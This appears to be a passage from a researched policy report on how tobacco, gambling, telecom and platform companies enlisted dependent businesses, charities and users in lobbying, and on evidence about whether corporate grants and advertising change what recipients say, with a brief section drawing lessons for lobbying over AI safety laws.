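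The campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded many voters. In a survey of 2,101 people in Victoria, 86 per cent said the campaign had made no difference to their view of plain packaging, and 8 per cent said it had made them more supportive. But an anti-smoking organisation published the survey, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The government did not change course, and plain packs became compulsory in December 2012. Manufacturers had predicted a boom in counterfeits, but in 2014 a British American Tobacco employee told a British government review that counterfeiting in Australia had fallen.

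Tobacco companies kept using the campaign's material after it failed, citing the Deloitte reports when Britain consulted on plain packaging in 2012. British American Tobacco also quoted the Tobacco Retailers Alliance, which it described as a coalition of 26,000 independent shopkeepers. It did not mention that the group got its money from a manufacturers' association that British American Tobacco helped to fund, according to *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, an analysis of the companies' evidence. The Australian convenience stores' association, which had left the campaign out of embarrassment, kept its ties to the industry. In 2023 it refused to tell a Senate inquiry how much tobacco and vaping money it had received, according to *New image, same tactics*, a study of vaping lobbyists.

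### Australian clubs, leagues and broadcasters

Australia's licensed clubs are member-owned venues that serve food and drink and, in most states, run gambling machines. They keep the after-tax profit from the machines and give some of it to local sports teams and charities. The clubs are therefore gambling operators, and the teams and charities depend on them.

In September 2010 Julia Gillard, Australia's prime minister, needed the vote of Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, to form a government. In return she agreed to make gamblers set a binding limit on their losses before playing a poker machine. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had estimated that year that people with serious gambling problems accounted for about 40 per cent of spending on the machines. The clubs that operated them stood to lose a lot of money if the limits worked, so nobody had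 to mislead the clubs about their interests.

In 2011 Clubs Australia and the hotels' association announced a campaign with a budget of about A$20 million. They called the limits un-Australian, warned that community sport would lose funding and targeted Labor politicians in marginal seats. In January 2012 Gillard abandoned the agreement and offered a trial in the Canberra area instead, and Wilkie withdrew his support. The campaign clearly worried Labor politicians, but it may not have decided the outcome. An opposition politician had become Speaker two months earlier, so Gillard needed Wilkie's vote less.

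The next dispute was about advertising. In 2023 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended phasing out all online gambling advertising over three years. The country's main football leagues earn sponsorship money from bookmakers and a share of the revenue from bets on their matches, and broadcasters sell bookmakers airtime. Both warned that a full ban would leave less money for community sport and free television coverage. Gambling companies spent an estimated A$188 million on advertising in 2024, down from A$239 million the year before, according to AdNews' *Gambling advertising laws tightened further* (2026). Free-to-air television has received about 68 per cent of such spending, which would be about A$128 million in 2024 if that share held.

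Australia's Parliament passed a weaker law in August 2026 (Dawson, 2026, *Australian Parliament passes Interactive Gambling Amendment Bill*). It limits the direct marketing of bonus offers and restricts when gambling advertisements can appear, but it doesn't ban them, and children may still see them (Young Witness, *Fewer ads, but no ban*). The government also added a register for people who want to opt out of gambling advertisements, even though a Senate inquiry had heard warnings that it would be ineffective (Evans, 2026, *Australian government pushes last-minute opt-out gambling ad register despite inquiry warnings*).

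The leagues and broadcasters kept income that a full ban would have taken from them. The bookmakers' association was still unhappy, having complained of "draconian and overreaching elements" in the bill, according to AdNews' *Betting industry calls for Senate inquiry into gambling advertising reforms* (2026). A compromise can satisfy the businesses that depend on an industry while leaving the industry itself dissatisfied, although the final law alone doesn't show whose lobbying produced it.

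### How exemptions split a coalition

British horse racing relies on bookmakers for a large part of its income. They pay a statutory levy of 10 per cent of their gross profit above a threshold from bets on British racing, sponsor races and pay for the right to show them. In April 2025 the Treasury proposed replacing the separate taxes on remote gambling with a single one. At the time, operators paid 15 per cent of their gross profit on online sports bets and 21 per cent on online casino games.

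Racing's leaders expected a single rate to raise the tax on racing bets. They estimated that a rate of 21 per cent would cost the sport at least £66 million a year, because bookmakers would offer worse odds and spend less on racing. On 10 September 2025 the sport held no race meetings and protested at Westminster instead. Its leaders argued that racing was different from online casinos and should be taxed differently, rather than that all gambling taxes should stay low.

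The November 2025 budget gave racing the exemption it wanted, keeping the tax on bets on British racing at 15 per cent. It raised the tax on online casino games to 40 per cent from April 2026 and set a new rate of 25 per cent for other online sports bets from April 2027. The bookmakers' trade body attacked the budget, while racing welcomed its exemption.

Racing may gain from the higher casino tax. A company that offers both now keeps more of each pound it wins on horse races than on casino games, so it has a reason to steer customers towards racing. A less profitable bookmaker may, however, cut its sponsorship. Racing and the bookmakers had a common interest in low taxes on racing bets, but racing had much less reason to defend online casinos, which compete with it for gamblers' money.

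Racing had asked for different treatment before it got the exemption, so we can't conclude from this case that the exemption changed its position. The timing is clearer in a smaller case from Colorado. In 2019, tobacco companies and Renaissance Solutions, a lobbying client from the cannabis industry, opposed a bill to tighten the state's rules on indoor smoking. Legislators then amended the bill to exempt cannabis retailers. *Cannabis industry lobbying in the Colorado state legislature in fiscal years 2010–2021* found that two days later, Renaissance Solutions changed its registered position from opposing the bill to monitoring it.

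Exemptions meant that Colorado's law covered fewer places and that the British government gave up tax revenue. They are still worthwhile for legislators if the exempted business causes little of the harm and accounts for much of the opposition's public appeal. Racing met both conditions better than online casinos did. Exempting Australia's clubs would have defeated the purpose of the betting limits, because so many of the machines were in clubs.

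### What carries over to AI

Deployers are already exempt from most AI safety laws, much as racing was given an exemption. If they behaved like racing, they would mostly take no position on these laws. When their associations oppose one anyway, the tobacco cases are a good reason to check whether someone else is paying for the campaign, but they don't show that anyone is. Restaurant associations in California and New South Wales reached their own view of smoking bans, and startups can do the same with AI laws.

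The research on smoking bans also suggests how to test predictions of economic harm. If opponents of California's SB 53 were right that such laws hurt small companies, the damage should now appear in objective data, such as release dates, prices for access to models, and startup formation in California compared with other states. Surveys of founders' fears would be much weaker evidence. The test would be harder than it was for restaurants, because AI providers sell the same models everywhere, so a law in one state may affect every state.

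The analogy is weaker in two other ways. Tobacco companies were united in opposing smoking bans and plain packaging, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law, so a startup that opposes such a law may be contradicting its own supplier. Startups also depend more heavily on AI models than restaurants did on smokers, and in that respect they are closer to clubs with gambling machines. A restaurant could still sell meals after a smoking ban, but a company whose product runs on a model has nothing to sell if a regulator withdraws the model and no substitute exists.

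Tobacco differs from AI most in the evidence of harm. Smoking kills about 7.7 million people a year, including 1.2 million who die from other people's smoke, according to figures that Nian and colleagues cite. By 2010 no informed shopkeeper could honestly doubt that cigarettes were deadly. The disasters that AI safety laws are meant to prevent have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. A founder who thinks the risk is small may be wrong but can believe it in good faith, so it is much harder to infer from the founder's position alone that money has influenced it.

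## How did telecom companies and online platforms enlist those who depended on them?

Restaurants could do business without tobacco companies, but many online sellers, app developers and drivers get most of their customers through one platform. The platform can also reach them at almost no cost, through an app or account page they open every day. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) sorts the ways platforms influence policy into five kinds and looks for each in the lobbying on the Digital Services Act, a European Union law agreed in 2022 on how platforms handle what their users post.

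| Kind of influence | What the company does | In the fight over the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Meets officials and legislators | Google disclosed 33 meetings with the European Commission in 2020 |
| Coalition building | Joins or funds groups that make its position look widely shared | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft funded Allied for Startups |
| Mobilisation | Asks its users or complementors to contact politicians | No sign of it |
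| Public relations | Advertises to the public | Facebook spent almost €7 million on German newspaper advertisements in nine months |
| Funding | Pays for research and events, or gives organisations a financial reason to agree | Google paid for a study that predicted an €85 billion loss before a draft of the law existed |

Allied for Startups had listed only one press release before 2020. It then issued ten on the EU's digital plans and commissioned research against limits on targeted advertising. Several members of the European Parliament complained that industry associations were "impersonating" small firms. Gorwa and colleagues relied partly on watchdog groups, which tend to write about lobbying that seems to have worked, and did not try to measure whether any of the lobbying changed the law.

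They suggest two reasons why the platforms didn't enlist their users. Europeans may trust large American companies less than Americans do, and European Commission officials, like the Indian regulator that ruled against Facebook, aren't elected.

AT&T funded charities through grants. Technology companies built coalitions by sponsoring two associations, the Connected Commerce Council and ACT. Uber and Airbnb mobilised drivers, riders and hosts, while the broadband industry's contractors faked a mobilisation. These methods overlap, because AT&T also asked charities it funded to write to a regulator.

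### Charities that wrote to the regulator for AT&T

In 2011 AT&T wanted to buy T-Mobile, a smaller rival. The purchase would have reduced the number of national mobile networks in the United States from four to three. At least two dozen charities that had received AT&T money wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to support it. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, traced the grants. The director of a homeless shelter in Louisiana wrote five months after the shelter received $50,000 from AT&T, and his letter did not mention the money.

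Some of the charities were tiny. Camp Diva, which sends teenage girls from inner-city Richmond, Virginia, to summer camp, had one employee, Angela Patton. AT&T gave it about $1,000 a year, enough for two more girls. The AT&T official who handled the donations told Patton about the merger and asked whether she could support it. "We are suffering right now and we need their support," she said later. AT&T's chief lobbyist also chaired its charitable foundation.

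Readers of the charities' letters often did not know who was funding the charities. Most of the charities had little at stake in the merger itself, so the grant was probably the main thing they stood to lose. The American Foundation for the Blind is a partial exception, because it gave a specific reason for its support and the $10,000 to $15,000 it received each year is small for a national charity. It said it would have written anyway because AT&T had supported phones that blind people could use. The head of a Michigan group for adults with special needs, which had received about $2,000, resented the suggestion that he wrote to protect his funding, but he also said that "everything is a two-way street". Nobody can check such denials individually, but researchers writing in ProMarket found that grants and friendly comments tend to coincide across many federal rules.

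An endorsement could hurt a group more than the grant helped it. GLAAD, a gay and lesbian rights organisation, backed the merger while a former AT&T executive sat on its board. Gay bloggers attacked the decision, and GLAAD's president and eight board members resigned, according to the Benton Institute's *AT&T insiders may offer edge with outside groups*. Despite the endorsements, the Justice Department sued to block the merger in August 2011, and AT&T abandoned it in December.

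### Comments from people who never wrote them

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 50 cents each. According to internal documents, the campaign aimed to show "widespread grassroots support" and give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

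Contractors were supposed to sign up real consumers by offering gift cards and prize draws, but nearly every contractor made up the responses, according to Common Dreams (2021). Two of them each invented responses for 1.5 million people, The Independent reported. Another copied details that hackers had stolen and posted online. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role.

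Even more fake comments supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, and another 1.6 million came from a source investigators could not identify. The number of comments was therefore a poor guide to public opinion and to which side had more money.

Unlike these fakes, the charities' letters came from people who chose to send them. A reporter could phone the director of the Louisiana shelter and ask why he had written. He may have been grateful or badly informed, but he had an opinion. The people whose names the contractors used had no part in the campaign and may have disagreed with it. An official who receives thousands of similar letters should first check that the senders exist and agreed to sign, then ask who paid for the campaign.

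### Small sellers and the Connected Commerce Council

Jake Ward, who warned Congress in 2019 against "overreacting", was president of the Connected Commerce Council, which started in 2018. The council's website named Facebook, Google, Amazon and the payments company Square as backers, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Ward's testimony is therefore weak evidence that small sellers believed their success depended on the platforms'.

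Many of the council's supposed members did not know they belonged to it. In 2022 its directory listed about 5,000 businesses. Reporters contacted 70 of them for Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members*, and 61 said they were not members. The council replied that all of them had accepted its terms when they signed up for things like events or free tools. One marketing consultant, who wanted Congress to rein in Google, thought she had registered for a webinar.

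Other members were willing to speak for the council. Alan Meyer, who owns a popcorn shop in Illinois, told Politico he was sorry that Amazon and Google funded it, but that small businesses could not pay for advocacy themselves. This is Olson's argument. David Espinoza, a boot-maker in Phoenix, put his name to a newspaper article opposing Arizona's investigation of Google. According to the Daily Herald's *Amazon, Facebook and Google turn to deep network of political allies*, the council had largely written the article, and Espinoza learned that Google supported the council only when a reporter called. He still backed Google, because its advertising tools had brought him customers. The sponsorship explains why his article appeared, but he seems to have believed its argument.

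The main bill before Congress in 2022 would have stopped the largest platforms from discriminating against rivals. In an earlier letter to Congress, Ward (2020) cited the Connected Commerce Council's own research, which found that 30 per cent of small businesses would have closed at least partly during the pandemic without digital tools. That shows the tools were valuable, but not that competition law would take them away from small sellers. A later survey, in the council's *Breaking Integrated Digital Tools and Services Hurts Small Businesses* (2022), was more relevant because it asked about a specific restriction. In it, 62 per cent of respondents opposed a ban on Amazon selling its own-brand goods in its marketplace, and 15 per cent supported one.

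Small Business Majority's *Scientific Opinion Poll* (2022), published at almost the same time, found that anti-competitive practices were harming small businesses. Each sponsor asked about the part of the issue that suited it, and both polls could be right, because a shopkeeper can value a tool and still resent the company that owns it.

Fear can also keep unhappy sellers quiet. In ILSR's *2022 Independent Business Survey* (2022), 55 per cent of sellers on Amazon's marketplace said they would not feel comfortable speaking out about how Amazon treated sellers. ILSR campaigns against monopolies and found its respondents through small-business groups and online, so the true share may be lower. Even so, if many unhappy sellers keep quiet and a sponsor pays for contented ones to travel to Washington, Congress will hear mostly from the second group.

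Amazon's rivals used the same method. Walmart, Oracle and the shopping-mall owner Simon Property Group backed the Free and Fair Markets Initiative, which claimed grassroots support for action against Amazon. Most of the supposed supporters whom reporters contacted denied being members, and one was long dead, according to Project DISCO's *Astroturf Exposé Reveals “Swampetition” at Work*, a technology-industry blog post about a Wall Street Journal investigation.

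The Connected Commerce Council survived the bad publicity. It spent $205,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a company that sells political data.

### Apple and the app developers' association

ACT, also known as The App Association, says it represents more than 5,000 app makers and device companies, and it has also commented on AI law. Apple provided more than half of the group's estimated $9 million in sponsorship in 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*. Apple was not a member, but four former ACT employees said the company played a dominant role in the group's policy positions, according to *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in The Star. The employees spoke anonymously, so their account is harder to check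 than the funding, which ACT confirmed.

Game World Observer noted that ACT named Apple as a sponsor, alongside Intel, AT&T, Verizon and Verisign. A member could therefore know that Apple contributed without knowing that it gave more than all the other sponsors combined.

ACT's members had reasons both to support and to oppose a law that opened iPhones to other app stores. Apple took up to 30 per cent of what customers spent in their apps, and such a law might have lowered that share. But Apple argued that its control kept apps safe, and a small, little-known developer has a lot to lose if customers become nervous about downloading apps. An association of developers could have taken either position in good faith, but Apple's share of ACT's budget makes it hard to tell whether the members would have chosen the one ACT took.

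### Drivers, riders and hosts

Uber and Lyft appealed directly to their drivers and riders. In 2020 they and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors instead of employees. Uber put messages supporting the measure in its app, where it was obvious who had sent them. Some drivers feared that employment would mean fixed shifts and fewer jobs, while others wanted the minimum wage, sick pay and unemployment insurance that employees get. A group of drivers sued Uber, saying the messages pressured them to support the measure. They had a point, since a driver who gets all their work through an app can't easily treat a political request in it as just another advertisement. About 59 per cent of voters approved the measure.

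Airbnb planned a more permanent organisation of its hosts. In November 2015, after San Francisco's voters rejected tighter limits on short lets, it announced that it would help hosts set up clubs in 100 cities to campaign for home-sharing. The hosts knew that Airbnb was behind the clubs, and they would lose rental income if a city capped the nights they could let. Gorwa and colleagues note that platforms with local suppliers, such as sellers and workers, have been particularly effective at mobilisation. Unlike most guests, hosts can also vote in the cities that regulate Airbnb.

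### How developers made Apple change its rules

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of the games company Epic, called ACT "Apple's fake 'small app developer' lobby". Two years earlier, Epic had created a coalition of developers to oppose Apple and concealed how much it controlled the group.

Spotify's dispute with Apple began in 2015, when Apple launched a competing music service. Apple made apps use its payment system for digital purchases and usually kept 30 per cent. Spotify could avoid the commission by selling subscriptions only on its website, but Apple's rules then barred it from telling users so inside the app. Spotify got little sympathy at first, according to *Counter-orchestration in Platform Ecosystems*, a history of the dispute that draws on 767 documents from a later trial. Journalists pointed out that Spotify paid musicians very little and that Apple had brought it many customers,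 and Apple tightened its rules.

Spotify then shifted its argument from its own costs to Apple's power over every developer. It complained to the European Commission in March 2019, and the Commission opened an investigation. In 2020 a co-founder of Basecamp, a much smaller software company, told a congressional inquiry that he lived in "constant fear" of Apple blocking his next update. Apple later rejected an update to Basecamp's email app, and well-known developers took Basecamp's side. Apple kept charging its commission but gave developers a right to appeal.

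In August 2020 Epic switched on a payment system that it had hidden in a routine update to Fortnite, then the App Store's highest-earning game, and offered players a 20 per cent discount for using it. Apple removed the game, as Epic had expected, and Epic responded with a lawsuit and an advertising campaign that it had prepared in secret. Epic also set up the Coalition for App Fairness and chose its 13 founding members, including Spotify and Basecamp. The coalition was officially independent, but the consultant who ran it reported to Epic. An Epic executive wrote in an internal email that smaller developers were sympathetic but "Epic is not sympathetic".

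The coalition fits the definition of a front group, although its members' complaints were real and predated it. France Digitale, an association of European startups, joined in 2021 even though one of its executives considered the coalition "biased". He said that startups risked removal from the App Store if they complained in their own names, so the association acted as a "firewall" for them.

Apple made concessions in stages. It halved the commission for developers earning less than $1 million a year and let all developers tell customers about other ways to pay, as long as they did so outside the app. In 2021 a US court rejected Epic's claim that Apple was a monopolist but ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment options. The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores since March 2024.

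Apple's lower commission could have split the coalition, because it gave small developers much of what they wanted and Epic nothing, but many small developers remained resentful. Apple's concession may have won less goodwill than the one made to British racing because Apple could change its rules again at any time, whereas the promise to racing was written into the tax code.

### The argument over European copyright law

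In 2019 the EU made platforms such as YouTube responsible for preventing users from uploading material that infringed copyright. It also gave press publishers new rights over platforms' use of their articles. Many musicians, publishers and film companies lobbied for the law, even though they reached much of their audience through the platforms. YouTube's chief executive urged video-makers who depended on the site to campaign against the law, and Google asked press publishers who depended on it to write to members of the European Parliament. The video-makers knew the request came from YouTube, and they had reason to worry, because filters for copied material can also block lawful videos. Digital-rights groups also opposed the law, mainly because they feared censorship.

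Kemmerling's *Saving the internet?* tests whether the campaign persuaded anyone by counting how often each side's arguments appeared in 3 million tweets and 1,010 newspaper articles. The campaign drew attention to the law in all eight languages studied, but the platforms' arguments won in only some of them. In Germany the press turned further against the law, up to 100,000 people demonstrated, and most German members of the European Parliament outside the Christian Democrats voted against it. In France the debate stayed favourable to the law, and more than 80 per cent of French members voted for it.

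Kemmerling gives two main reasons for the difference. First, the French were already more critical of the platforms. Some 56 per cent of them thought existing measures against illegal content were ineffective, compared with 38 per cent of Germans. Second, French cultural businesses were much smaller. The average newspaper publisher had about 17 employees in France and 236 in Germany. French supporters could present the law as protection for struggling artists, while German opponents could present it as a favour to Axel Springer, a large publisher.

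The platforms therefore lost the public argument in France but not across Europe. Kemmerling doesn't claim to explain why the law passed. Rights-holders had also lobbied officials and legislators more heavily than the platforms had, and the two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause.

### When dependent businesses revolt

The revolts arose from a grievance that many businesses shared. Apple's commission applied to developers of every size, and Spotify made progress only after it presented its complaint as one that affected other developers too. Proposition 22, by contrast, divided drivers, some of whom wanted what the companies were offering.

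Opposition to a platform also needed a participant that could survive retaliation. Spotify and Epic had large businesses outside the App Store, so Apple could hurt them but not close them down. Small developers could then join a campaign led by a large company or an association. Amazon's sellers had grievances, but many couldn't reach as many customers elsewhere, and no seller of Epic's size led them.

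Finally, the rebels needed an authority willing to act. The European Commission took up Spotify's complaint and the EU later passed a law, while similar bills on app stores stalled in Congress. These conditions come from a few well-known disputes, and revolts that failed early leave fewer records, so a dispute could meet all three and still fail.

Most businesses that build on AI models could survive retaliation more easily than app developers could, because many can switch providers and the large ones have other income. So if they stay silent about a safety law, fear of their provider is usually a less likely reason than it was for Amazon's sellers. But these businesses have most reason to complain about prices and terms of access, which safety laws rarely cover. A legislator who wants their support for a safety bill may therefore have to include something about access.

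## Does money change what recipients say, or does it go to those who already agree?

Some of the charity leaders who backed AT&T's merger denied that its grants had influenced them, and they may have been right. Companies usually prefer to fund groups that already like them, so recipients will tend to agree with their funders even if the money never changes anyone's mind. Researchers call this selection, as opposed to influence, where the recipient would have said something different without the money.

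Suppose a company that opposes a new law funds 20 of the 100 charities in a state. Eighteen of those 20 (90 per cent) oppose the law, compared with 32 of the other 80 (40 per cent). If the same 18 opposed it before they got any money, the company funded charities that already agreed with it. If only eight of the 20 did, the same 40 per cent as elsewhere, then ten changed sides after the money arrived. A legislator who knows only the charities' current positions can't tell which happened.

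A funder and a recipient may also agree because they work in the same field. Drug companies' foundations, for example, tend to support health charities, and both the companies and the charities comment on health rules. Or the money may help a recipient express an opinion it already held, as when a charity that always opposed a law can now pay someone to write its submission.

Whether a company's money changed a charity's position matters to anyone weighing the charity's testimony. If it did, the testimony is poor evidence of what the charity thinks. If the company chose the charity for views it already held, the charity is sincere and its arguments deserve a hearing, though legislators might have heard from fewer such charities without the money.

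### What would separate selection from influence?

The simplest test is to check what a recipient said before the money arrived. If the money changed what recipients say, their earlier statements shouldn't correlate with the grants they later receive. But this test can mislead, because a charity that hopes for a grant may soften its position in advance, and a company may pay afterwards for help it has already had.

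Comparing the same organisation in different years gives stronger evidence. If a charity agrees with a company more in the years when it gets a grant than in the years when it doesn't, lasting features such as its ideology or field of work can't explain the difference. But this comparison also misses lasting influence, because a charity that has received a grant every year for 20 years has no unfunded years to compare.

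The best evidence would come from a change in funding that has nothing to do with the recipient's views, such as a donor going bankrupt or a court ending its giving programme. If the recipients then became more critical than similar groups that kept their funding, the money had probably been restraining their criticism. Such changes are rare, and a recipient that loses its funding may keep its old position out of habit or in the hope of attracting a similar donor.

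### Corporate grants and comments on federal rules

The most thorough study of charities, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), uses the first two tests. It matches the tax records of corporate foundations to comments on US federal regulations. Before a federal agency makes a rule, it must normally publish a draft, accept public comments (usually for 30 to 60 days) and consider them. Officials may trust a non-profit's comment more than a company's because they expect non-profits to be independent of business or opposed to it.

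The researchers started with 1,397 companies that had been on either of two lists of large US companies between 1995 and 2016. Of these, 532 had a charitable foundation, whose tax return lists every grant above $5,000. The comments came from a government website and covered 2003 to 2016. At least one comment came from each of 892 of the companies and 11,002 non-profits that had received a grant from the foundations.

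Their first finding is that a company and a non-profit were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had given the non-profit money that year or the year before. In simplified form, they estimated:

co-comment = β × recent grant + pair effect + year effect + error

Each observation covers one company and one non-profit in one year. The pair effect controls for everything about the two organisations that stays the same over time, such as a shared interest in banking. β therefore measures how much more often the same pair comments on the same rule after a recent grant.

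On average, they did so in 0.175 per cent of the observations. When the researchers controlled only for the year, a recent grant was associated with an increase of 1.167 percentage points, more than six times the average. The increase fell to 0.133 points, or 76 per cent of the average, when they compared each pair only with itself, and to 0.080 points, or 46 per cent, when they also controlled for how active each organisation was in each year.

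Comparing each company-charity pair with itself over time removes almost nine-tenths of the raw association. When a company and a charity it funds take part in the same dispute, the main reason is probably that they already had a lot in common. Some of that nine-tenths could still be influence, because the comparison also removes the effect of a grant that arrives every year.

The timing of the grants fits influence better than a slow growth in shared interests. In the strictest version of the test, grants made just before a comment predicted that donor and recipient would comment on the same rule, but grants made the year after did not.

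For about one in ten of an average company's comments, a non-profit it had recently funded commented on the same rule. Companies gave about $251 million a year to non-profits that commented on the same rules as they did, equal to 47 per cent of what the researchers estimate the companies spent lobbying the same agencies.

### Did the comments become more alike?

The second finding concerns what the comments said. The researchers used latent semantic analysis, a method that turns each comment into a list of numbers. A program counts the words, gives more weight to words that few other documents use, and groups words that tend to appear together. The similarity of two comments is then the cosine of the angle between their lists, *a* and *b*:

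similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if two comments use the same words in the same proportions, and close to 0 if they share almost no words.

When a company and a non-profit commented on the same rule, their comments were more similar if the company had recently funded the non-profit. The difference was 4.7 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the similarity scores vary). Comparing the same pair with and without a recent grant gave a difference of 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation. This estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. Comparing organisations of the same type writing to the same agency gave 3.2 per cent, with similar uncertainty.

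These effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation moves a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average could reflect a few charities that copied a donor's text and many that changed nothing.

Two comments can also use the same words to argue opposite things. To check for this, Bertrand and colleagues scored how negative each comment was, using a list of negative words designed for financial documents. Recent grants had no reliable effect on whether the two comments matched in tone. The researchers conclude that the extra similarity doesn't hide disagreement, but the same result also gives no sign that money brought the two sides' attitudes closer together. The test may be too crude to settle the matter, since a commenter can be negative because they think a rule is too strict or because they think it is too weak.

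### Did regulators respond?

When agencies finish a rule, they publish a discussion of the comments they received. The third finding is that this discussion was more similar to a company's comment, by 16 per cent of a standard deviation, if a non-profit the company had recently funded had also commented. At agencies that usually name commenters, officials cited such companies 33 per cent more often. These comparisons are between companies that commented on the same rule, and they account for some companies being generally more persuasive than others.

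A company that cares a lot about a rule may mobilise charities, write a better comment and send lobbyists to meet officials, all at the same time. The researchers controlled for lobbying spending and their estimates hardly changed, but they knew only how much a company had spent on lobbying an agency, not how much it had spent on each rule.

Fisman, one of the researchers, put the finding more strongly in a summary also called *Hall of Mirrors*, writing that "the content of regulations" became more similar to the company's comments. But the study measured only the discussion, because the legal text of a rule is too terse to compare with a letter. It provides evidence that companies got more attention, but nobody has shown from these data that they got different rules.

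Research on Congress suggests that lobbying coalitions benefit from having varied members. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied the positions of 13,000 organisations on 4,700 bills, according to Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*. The variety of groups on each side mattered more than their number or how much they spent. A bill was 9 percentage points more likely to get a committee's consideration if its supporters' variety, relative to its opponents', was above average rather than below average. A charity for disabled people adds more variety to a telecom company's coalition than another telecom company would.

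### Bought comments or well-timed grants?

Bertrand and colleagues describe two possible explanations for their results. Non-profits may change what they say in their comments to please a donor, or a company may notice that a non-profit already agrees with it about a coming rule and donate then so that the non-profit can afford to comment. They find the second explanation harder to believe because it requires such precise targeting, but they call their own evidence circumstantial.

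The targeting seems somewhat plausible. The researchers point out that large companies employ people who follow the agencies every day. They also found that non-profits with expertise in an agency's work were more likely to get grants from a company when it was commenting on that agency's rules. A company would behave this way whether it was looking for useful allies or trying to buy influential ones.

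The Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for better access to housing and credit for minorities, received $150,000 from Bank of America in 2010. The next year both told a regulator that a proposed mortgage rule would shut borrowers out by demanding large down payments. The institute told Chicago Booth that funding had never influenced its advocacy, and that banks repeating its recommendations is evidence that it has persuaded them. The case is ambiguous because a similarity score can't establish who persuaded whom.

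Documents and admissions make the answer clearer in a few cases. In 2014 Florida's branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, supported weaker energy-efficiency goals sought by Florida Power and Light, a power company that had given it $225,000. The branch's comments copied the company's lobbying material word for word, and its director later said that "if we wanted the money", the branch had to support the power companies' position. In St Louis, a coal company stopped giving to another NAACP branch after the branch criticised fossil fuels, reportedly explaining, "We only give money to our friends." The coal company was selecting recipients who agreed with it, but its decision also warned other recipients that they could lose funding if they criticised fossil fuels.

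In two other cases, an organisation's position changed after a gift. A children's dentistry association described soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but called the evidence "unclear" after a $1 million donation from the Coca-Cola Foundation. Save the Children stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010, the year after it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. The timing suggests the gifts may have had an influence, though organisations also change their priorities for other reasons. Journalists and campaigners noticed these cases because they looked scandalous, so the cases can't show how common such changes are.

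The biggest gap in the statistics is charities that say nothing because of a grant, since they leave no comment to count. The data also leave out gifts from company executives and gifts that companies make directly rather than through a foundation, and a company with something to hide would probably use one of those.

### How much corporate charity is political?

Some of the same researchers had already studied whether companies give with politics in mind. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) used changes in the committee membership of the US House of Representatives as something close to an outside shock. A legislator who joins a new committee may gain power over a bank's business. A charity in that legislator's district is no more deserving than before, but a gift to it may now help the bank by pleasing the legislator.

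For each company and legislator, the researchers counted the issues the company lobbied on that the legislator's committees also covered. A 1 per cent increase in this count was associated with a 0.637 per cent increase in donations from the company's political action committee, which gives money to election campaigns, and a 0.040 per cent increase in gifts from the company's foundation to charities in the legislator's district. Giving also fell when a legislator left office, and recovered later.

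They then assumed that all the campaign donations were political. If all the charitable giving were political too, it should respond just as strongly to committee seats. Its response was about 6.3 per cent as strong (0.040/0.637), which implies that about 6.3 per cent of it was political. US companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political share would be $1.13 billion. That is 2.5 times what political action committees gave to candidates and 35 per cent of spending on federal lobbying.

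The estimate that 6.3 per cent of corporate charity is political assumes that a committee seat raises the value of charitable gifts and campaign donations by the same proportion. If it raises the value of campaign donations twice as much, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6 per cent. On either figure, most corporate giving is not meant to win over members of Congress, so a grant alone is weak evidence of a political motive. But the estimate leaves out gifts meant to impress regulators or the public. The study also tests only the donor's motives, and a charity may accept a politically motivated gift without changing what it says.

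### Advertisers and the news

News organisations depend on advertisers much as charities depend on donors. The main difficulty in telling whether advertising changes coverage is that readers' tastes affect both. A magazine whose readers smoke will attract cigarette advertisements, and its editors may also think that its readers don't want to hear about lung cancer.

*Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) examined 99 US magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. In a given year, 11.9 per cent of magazines without cigarette advertisements published an article on the risks of smoking, compared with 8.3 per cent of those with them. That difference could be due to chance. Among women's magazines, the figures were 11.7 and 5.0 per cent, a difference that was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for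 other influences on coverage.

How much cigarette advertising money a magazine took predicted its coverage of the risks of smoking better than whether it took any. A magazine that got 6 per cent of its advertising revenue from cigarettes, the average, was 38 per cent less likely to cover the risks in a given year than one with no cigarette advertising, with a margin of error from 18 to 55 per cent. If influence explains this, a fairly small share of income was enough to change coverage. But the adjustments could not remove every difference between magazines, and the result may reflect selection if tobacco companies avoided magazines that wrote about cancer.

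Car recalls allow a better test. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie and colleagues, 2021) compared car makers' advertising in US newspapers with the papers' coverage of safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers covered a manufacturer's recalls less if it had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

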